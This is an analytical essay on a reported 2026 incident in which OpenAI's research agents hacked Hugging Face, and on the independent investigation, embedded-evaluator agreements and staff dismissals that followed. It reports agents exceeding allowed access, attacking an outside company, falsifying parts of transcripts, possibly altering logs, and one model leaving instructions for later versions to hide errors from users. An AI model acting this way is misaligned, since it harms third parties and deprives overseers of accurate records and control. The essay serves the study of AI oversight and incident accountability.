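The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another summarized a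 malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no case of the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

A model from another developer could have repeated part of the analysis as a check. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

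### How the missing transcripts came to light

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts and part of a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal store of software packages. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The full set of 1.2 million board entries, mostly fragments of files, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they proposed that OpenAI provide much broader data. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the data already provided.

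During the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators matched only three of these to an agent. OpenAI's search later matched six. The company then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

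OpenAI had assembled this set by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find examples of what a company already knows about but can easily miss everything else. For the third visit, it searched instead for every agent that had used the main board during the period, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the enlarged set. By the same calculation as for a sample of findings, agents missing from the set wrote no more than about 5% of the messages, at 95% confidence. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators estimated that they had covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

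An assessor studying escalation could check a company's incident tracker against its monitoring alerts in the same way. OpenAI also deserves some credit for repeating an unflattering test, reporting the result and inviting the investigators back.

### What the logs can prove

Machine records are good evidence of sequence, scale and timing. Wijk and colleagues used them to establish details that no employee could have supplied from memory: roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, about 700 of those had joined the attack, and activity had peaked on July 11.

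The records also let the investigators check whether any agent had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had briefly considered it, but none that had done it. OpenAI staff therefore had to learn of the attack some other way, although hundreds of agents had recorded their actions as they took them.

But logs need testing like any other evidence. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from the known times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. In a study of escalation, an error that large could place a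 warning after the decision it should have informed, though it would hardly matter in a history of the whole week.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could see. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI did not observe the same attempts. Agents could also have altered the message board, because they gained administrator access to the system that stored it the day before OpenAI copied it on July 20. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

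The best protection against a doctored log is a second log kept by someone else. Hugging Face had its own records, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face said it had cut off the intruders on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts match that account. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of what its responders told their managers.

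### The questions OpenAI left out

The July 29 agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last one. None of the questions was about employees, and the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's investigation process and planned remediation.

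OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. The investigators give the official period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all their data came from the last week. OpenAI has since disclosed two alerts from within the official period, one on June 27 and one on July 5, but the investigators could not assess how staff had responded because none of the seven questions covered it. An earlier sighting in May and the detection on July 19 fell outside the official period.

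So the investigation does not show who inside OpenAI knew what, or when. Even if the investigators had a perfect transcript of all 1,200 agents and read it without error, they would not learn from it whether a manager had opened an incident ticket.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several said that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. An assessor of escalation would have asked each of them when they learned this and whom they told. It would be important evidence if one of them had known in May, but they may have found out only in July, while reconstructing the attack, in which case their remark isn't evidence about earlier warnings.

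### OpenAI's account of the warnings

The table follows OpenAI's technical report. The investigators had not seen that document before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

| Date (2026) | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What followed, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
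| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control, shut the store down and began repairs; testing resumed on July 7 |
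| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and concluded that its own agents were probably involved |

OpenAI's report says that on July 5 and 6, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders had identified the board on June 27, eight days earlier, so by OpenAI's own account, people in the company knew about the board while the leaders of its incident response did not.

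What happened to the finding in between is less clear. The responders may have closed their ticket without passing it on. They may have reported "unusual traffic from a hacking test", which would have been accurate but too mild to alarm anyone. Or a leader may have received a full description and not understood why it mattered. The phrase "not apparent" is consistent with all three explanations. The June ticket, its list of recipients and the notes that responders handed over in July would probably show which is right.

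It also matters whether the on-call staff had the authority to let the test continue. If they did, they made a bad decision on June 27, but it was theirs to make. If they didn't, they should have referred the decision to someone who did. OpenAI doesn't say whether they had that authority, but it now plans to clarify who may decide to pause or terminate such activity, which suggests that the staff on duty had no clear rule. OpenAI also doesn't name the team that saw the board in May or say whom that team told.

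Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is fair, though the warnings are easier to recognize in retrospect, since scanning a network is roughly what one would expect from a model in a hacking test. The response on July 5 was also serious. Staff took the compromised system offline that day, removed the shared credentials, and reported the weakness to the software's maker the next day. The agents then got out through a different weakness, so better communication might not have prevented the attack. But leaders who knew that the agents had been coordinating for weeks would have had a good reason not to resume testing on July 7.

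OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack with its own tests. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own inquiry. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identified this exchange, which OpenAI described in a talk in August, as the moment the company found out that it was responsible. OpenAI then moved quickly and disclosed the incident on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

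According to the technical report, teams reported regularly to executive leadership once they had identified the scope of the activity. The report doesn't give the dates when an executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee first heard of the message board. Outside lawyers took part in the response, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. As with the WilmerHale review, OpenAI might claim legal privilege over some of the records that would contain those dates.

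OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It also announced new escalation rules, under which its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, with round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An assessor could test both deadlines against a sample of alerts, which isn't possible with most published safety commitments.

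OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, although OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. But responders had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and partly understood it. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who answered it had recognized the danger and been able to stop the test. The rule about pausing addresses that problem more directly.

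### METR's proposal and the dispute over access

METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Soon after the disclosure, METR proposed that developers log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaves and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, these researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and retrain the models to see what had caused the behavior. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

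The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. The investigators had transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The investigators also could not investigate how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Critics thought these terms far too restrictive. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and the questions, withheld the main model and kept the right to redact, and that METR would need the company's goodwill to be invited again. Some argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn rather than put their names to such a limited investigation.

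Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in their report. They wrote that they had known they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions on the questions in scope and called OpenAI's openness with data and staff a strong precedent.

If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, without the test that exposed the missing transcripts. The investigators were therefore probably right to stay and examine the agents' behavior. The critics have the stronger argument about the investigation's scope, because readers told that independent researchers investigated the incident may assume they also examined the company's conduct.

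Even the full version of METR's proposal would only partly fix this. It would cover the safeguards in force and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes, but it is mainly about why a model misbehaved. It would need an added question about which employees saw the early signs and whom they told. That question would be among the easiest to answer, since answering it requires no access to a model and reveals little about how OpenAI trains one.

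An invited investigator can ask that question only if the developer agrees, but the Federal Trade Commission and committees of the US Senate can demand documents even if the company objects. For this incident, a useful request could be short: the May team's messages about what it had seen, the June 27 ticket with its list of recipients, the on-call staff's advice, and whatever material the people who approved the restart on July 7 had at the time.

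## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under their agreement with OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators could not examine how employees had handled the earlier warnings. On September 12, 2026, seventeen days after the investigators' report came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much closer access. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, promising "employee-like access" to internal company systems, as quoted by Boise State Public Radio. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described access "comparable to an employee's".

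Both phrases are vague, because employees of the same company have access to very different information. A safety researcher can usually search internal messages and ask a colleague a question without permission, but probably can't read the board's minutes. To find out whether a warning reached decision-makers, an assessor would need access to the messages, the staff and the minutes. Employees also can't normally publish what they learn, so an evaluator needs at least the right to publish in addition to an employee's access.

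### Accenture at Anthropic

On September 18, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes assessing models' alignment, testing safeguards and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make models misbehave). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

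Anthropic described a role for embedded evaluators that goes well beyond testing models. It wrote that they can follow decisions about how a company builds and deploys its models, speak directly to employees, verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. An evaluator who could actually do all this could trace a warning from the person who raised it to the release decision.

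Anthropic was still working out many of the details and noted that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company plans to give more information as the work begins, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. For a study of escalation, the important details are whether Faculty's staff can read internal messages, whether Anthropic chooses the people they talk to, and who can remove passages from their reports.

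Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around its Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic.

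On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the commercial-business condition. It sells services built on Claude, so it could lose sales by reporting that Claude is dangerous, even if its evaluation fee is fixed. The SEC's independence rules would probably bar a firm with such a joint business from auditing Anthropic's accounts.

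In Accenture's favor, it has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's business would probably hurt it less than losing access would hurt a small research group. The partnership is also not exclusive. Accenture intends to do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic promised to name other evaluators "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

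One candidate was METR, which was discussing a trial of some elements of embedded evaluation at its own expense. METR was then nearly halfway through its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it already had some of the access Anthropic was describing. Critics have questioned METR's independence too. One of them, former White House AI adviser David Sacks, pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Using several evaluators is a reasonable response, since a commercial partner and a nonprofit have different reasons to go easy on a developer.

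### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research specializes in testing models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how to evaluate AI systems. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

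According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the September White House accord. thezvi observed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

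| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
| Duration | No length given by OpenAI | Four months | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | No length given by OpenAI |
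| Access to staff | OpenAI's description mentions no interviews | Employees whom OpenAI approves | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Internal messages | No | No | No | No |
| Publication | Findings | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses |
| Redaction | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information | Confidential information |

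METR can set its own priorities for the selected run, sample checkpoints and training records, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But it can't follow up on what it finds by examining other runs. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two organizations still have to settle the scope.

Apollo has the largest announced commitment of time. If its six people work full time for four months, they will do nearly four times as much work as METR did in its study of Anthropic's research. They will assess four claims about subversion, which means an attempt by a model to undermine its developer's efforts to align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning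 behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a possible example that OpenAI had published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors from users.

Goodfire's task looks more like ordinary contract work, as thezvi remarked. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it may still do more good as OpenAI's supplier than as its auditor.

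The agreements allow more public disclosure than OpenAI's earlier contracts did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The contract terms themselves were confidential, so an assessor could not have told readers what the contract had kept it from finding out unless OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's new right to explain its conditions and limitations in public as an essential part of the pilot. Most of what outsiders know about the rules for Apollo's conversations with staff comes from its use of that right.

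### What Apollo can do with an employee's remark

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest candidates. A developer has good reason to control these interviews, since a careless remark could reveal valuable training methods. But the list of approved employees can omit those who know about a warning even if nobody is trying to hide them. If 200 people at a company work on safety, three of them know about a particular warning, and the company approves 20 of the 200 at random, there is about a 73% chance that none of the three is on the list. Choosing people for their expertise in Apollo's four claims would improve the odds of including someone who knows about a warning related to subversion, but could reduce the odds for other warnings.

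An employee who isn't on the list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This hardly matters for a technical question, because OpenAI can approve the employee and the conversation can continue. But an employee who wants to say that a manager ignored a warning can't consult Apollo without the company finding out, and may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

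If an approved researcher tells Apollo that a team leader saw a worrying result in May and told nobody, Apollo can't publish this on the researcher's word. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true, or establish the fact independently. These rules restrict what Apollo publishes, so it can presumably still use the remark to decide where to look next, which may be the most valuable use of the interviews.

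There is a good case for requiring confirmation. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman passed on several allegations he had heard from Mira Murati and never checked, and an employee talking to Apollo could be equally mistaken. But under the attestation rule, the company decides whether to confirm claims that would embarrass it. The alternative is independent evidence. Apollo can often confirm what a model did because it has access to training records and flagged behavior, but without internal messages it will struggle to confirm what one employee told another.

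If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In a financial audit in the United States, a company that refuses to sign the representations its auditor requests can't get a clean opinion. Apollo's right is weaker, because OpenAI can release a model without a clean opinion from Apollo, but it at least prevents OpenAI from refusing in secret. Readers may still not know whether OpenAI refused because a claim is true and damaging or because the employee got it wrong. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI refused, and the general subject of each.

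OpenAI could also attest to something weaker than what the researcher said. If the researcher told Apollo that the Safety Advisory Group never saw the May result, OpenAI might offer to confirm that the group "received a summary of testing from the period", which could be true even if the summary left out that result. Apollo would do better to write the statement itself and ask OpenAI to confirm or correct it.

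Before publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can also withhold information during the assessment if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavorable. This rule is better than none, but it is hard to enforce because an unfavorable finding about a training method is very likely to contain confidential information about it.

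### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most practical objection, which was that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging tool that OpenAI's staff use, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Slack is important for assessing how staff escalate concerns because colleagues discuss a finding there on the day they make it, before anyone knows whether it will become an embarrassment. The messages are dated and show who was in the conversation. In an interview six months later, the same people may misremember how worried they were.

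Slack access also has drawbacks. OpenAI's messages must contain a lot that is unrelated to safety, including personal matters and product plans. Employees who know outsiders are reading may also move their frank conversations elsewhere, so the assessor would see only what people were happy to write in public channels. As a compromise, OpenAI could let assessors search the safety and incident teams' messages for particular models and dates, with someone from the company present. Assessors could learn a lot this way without browsing the whole company's correspondence.

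Other critics objected to the narrow scopes. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the terms of METR's work extremely narrow, but he considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

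Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine concluded that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its facts, but the terms it describes match the assessors' announcements.

The most important objection for internal communication is thezvi's point that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors examine models, tests and monitors. None of them is responsible for finding out whether the Safety Advisory Group approved a model without receiving an important result.

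OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said its procedures balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and that assessors can request further contacts and get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

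Confidentiality justifies some of the restrictions, especially those on unreleased models, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the company's own commitments. An assessor could use a list of models, their release dates and the Safety Advisory Group's agendas to check whether the group reviewed each model before release, and would need to know almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models. Next year, readers will be able to judge the argument that this is only a first phase by whether the later phases are broader. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as having the weaker position in such negotiations, because no uniform rules specify what a developer must provide. Evaluators can ask for more in 2027, but OpenAI will still be free to refuse.

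### What METR and Apollo asked for

METR published its proposal for assessing alignment in October. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the proposal as a broad survey of misalignment and concedes that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR wrote that people running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This standard is more precise than Altman's phrase because it specifies the kind of employee. It is also narrower, since an employee who studies model behavior needs training code and simulation tools but does not particularly need the safety committee's papers.

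METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* collects several guides, including this proposal. Another guide covers whether the AI agents a developer uses internally could do serious damage undetected. The answer depends partly on people, because a monitor's alert is useless if nobody acts on it. An assessor who followed an alert to see who responded would be studying escalation, even if METR didn't call it that.

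Apollo Research had argued for broader access before it signed. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it wrote that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls, including how it responds to concerning behavior, as on the model. Apollo has also proposed assessments of whole training runs that would cover "the process by which the developer responded to warning signs". Assessors would then look directly at what people did with risk information.

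A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a design in which a developer states safety claims, evaluators verify or falsify them, and the public can read the results. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants employee-level access to all relevant data, logs and documents for a fully independent assessment, so that an evaluator could find unfavorable information even if the developer tried to hide it.

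The OpenAI pilot keeps the claims and the public reports but drops much of that access, and all its claims are about models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out earlier versions of the same four claims and argued that a developer must be able to make them confidently to continue safely. Apollo could add a claim about people, such as "every flagged attempt at subversion reached the Safety Advisory Group within a week". It could test this claim by the same method, since a single flagged attempt that took a month would falsify it. The records of flagged behavior would list the attempts, so OpenAI would only have to add the dates when the group heard of them.

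### If a researcher's warning had been dropped

Suppose that in January a safety researcher at OpenAI reads 200 records from a training run and finds that the model hid its mistakes from reviewers in 12 of them. She posts the result on Slack and sends her manager a memo recommending a delayed release. The manager leaves the result out of the papers for the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI releases the model in February. This fictional case can be used to compare what an assessor could discover under each agreement.

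METR might find the behavior without knowing that anyone else had. If the model came from the run METR is studying, METR's staff could sample the same kind of records and see the model hiding its mistakes. The monitoring records would also show whether one of OpenAI's automated monitors had flagged the behavior. METR could report that OpenAI had released a model with a serious fault, but it wouldn't have the Slack post or the memo, so its report would be the same whether the researcher had warned her manager or never noticed anything. If the model came from another run, METR would probably learn nothing.

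Goodfire might detect the same fault by studying the model's internal workings, and would tell OpenAI's researchers about it. The company could lose this second warning in the same way as the first. However, Goodfire would know exactly what it had reported and when, so it could later ask who had received its finding and what they had done. All four organizations could trace their own findings this way with almost no effort. The results would probably overstate how well OpenAI handles warnings from its own employees, since a company is likely to take more care with a warning from an outsider who may publish.

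Transluce would have some of OpenAI's alignment test results and some of its safety case documents. If the researcher's result were among those test results, Transluce could see that the documents left it out. But her result came from reading training records, so it might not appear in any formal test. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but this restriction would presumably end once OpenAI released the model.

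The follow-on assessment planned for early 2027 could reveal more, because Transluce would receive information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. How much it could reveal would depend on the information. Transluce could see that the 12 cases were missing if it received the committee's papers for the February release. If it received only a presentation about how results are supposed to reach the committee, it could judge only the design of the process, which may be sound in this example. So far, OpenAI and Transluce have announced only a shared intention to do this work.

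Faculty's evaluators could discover an equivalent failure at Anthropic if they get the access the company described in September. They could talk to the researcher, follow the release decision and compare her account with Anthropic's commitments. They would still need the right to publish what they found, and Accenture would have to be willing to criticize a business partner.

Apollo would have the best chance of hearing about the warning. Hiding mistakes from reviewers could well count as subversion, which is within Apollo's scope, and its staff can interview people. If OpenAI had approved the researcher as a contact, she could describe the memo to them. Apollo could then confirm from the training records that the model had hidden its mistakes and publish that finding, subject to redaction. To report that she had warned her manager, Apollo would need an attestation from OpenAI or independent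 proof, and the best proof would be in messages that Apollo can't read. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal but might not be able to explain what the researcher had said.

If OpenAI had not approved her, she would have to decide whether to contact Apollo, knowing that Apollo would involve OpenAI before hearing her out. She would also know that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the previous October, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety.

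## Three dismissals at OpenAI and the protection of staff who talk to outsiders

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak and Balesni had also helped with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the company dismissed them, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Assessors still have to deal with the consequences, because their interviews depend on employees being willing to talk.

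### What each side says

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He had joined the company to study chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Balesni studied the same subject and ran alignment tests. Before that, he was a founding member of Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Wang co-led the program that produces OpenAI's safety cases.

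On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, security staff called in the three researchers that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The press was reporting the firings by October 1.

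The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

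Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave fuller answers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's story. They said Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. Balesni, they said, had been promoting an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By their account, Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

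OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also claimed to have uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

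### What remains unknown

OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. They had also heard rumors that someone had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI never raised this with them.

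Both sides may be right about the policies, because a general rule against sharing trade secrets can be clear while the rules for working with outside investigators are unfinished. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt. If that authorization was written down, a dated copy would show what it covered.

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because messages that could have shown a leak, or cleared the researchers of one, may no longer exist. Korbak called using them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect people if someone steals a phone. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

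The researchers' outspokenness doesn't settle the question either. All three had publicly voiced alarm, which fits their view that OpenAI wanted to get rid of them. But OpenAI had evidently tolerated a good deal of dissent before September. Hundreds of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" that he was allowed to criticize the company, according to thezvi.

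On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They wanted answers by November 13. No reply appears to be public, and a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel one.

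OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that there may be legal and ethical reasons for this. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold an explanation from the researchers themselves, who have asked for one in writing. The board could let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and report only whether it supports the company's stated reasons.

### How the dismissals affect interviews

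Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds to fire all three, their former colleagues know only that the company dismissed people who worked with outside safety groups, that one of them was the official contact for an outside investigation, and that some used a common messaging app. A careful employee can't tell from these facts which conversations would be safe. If OpenAI acted on a pretext, the colleagues have even more reason to worry, but they see the same facts.

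Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He didn't say how many, and he has an interest in the dispute, so an assessor would want to ask the staff directly. Wang said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that employees might be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI counters that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organizations.

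Fear makes an employee's silence much less informative. For example, an assessor might think there is a 30% chance that a team's warning got lost, and interview one member who would know. If an employee who felt free to speak would mention a lost warning 80% of the time and never invent one, silence lowers that chance to about 8%. If fear reduces the 80% to 20%, silence lowers the chance only to about 26%. More interviews would help if employees decided independently whether to speak, but they have all heard about the same dismissals, so ten employees may all stay silent for the same reason.

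Such interviews could help establish what happened in a case described in the House Democrats' letter. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats write that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If this is accurate, executives heard and overruled this warning, unlike the June sighting of the agents' message board. An assessor would want to hear from the two employees and the executives, but the employees now have more reason to be cautious.

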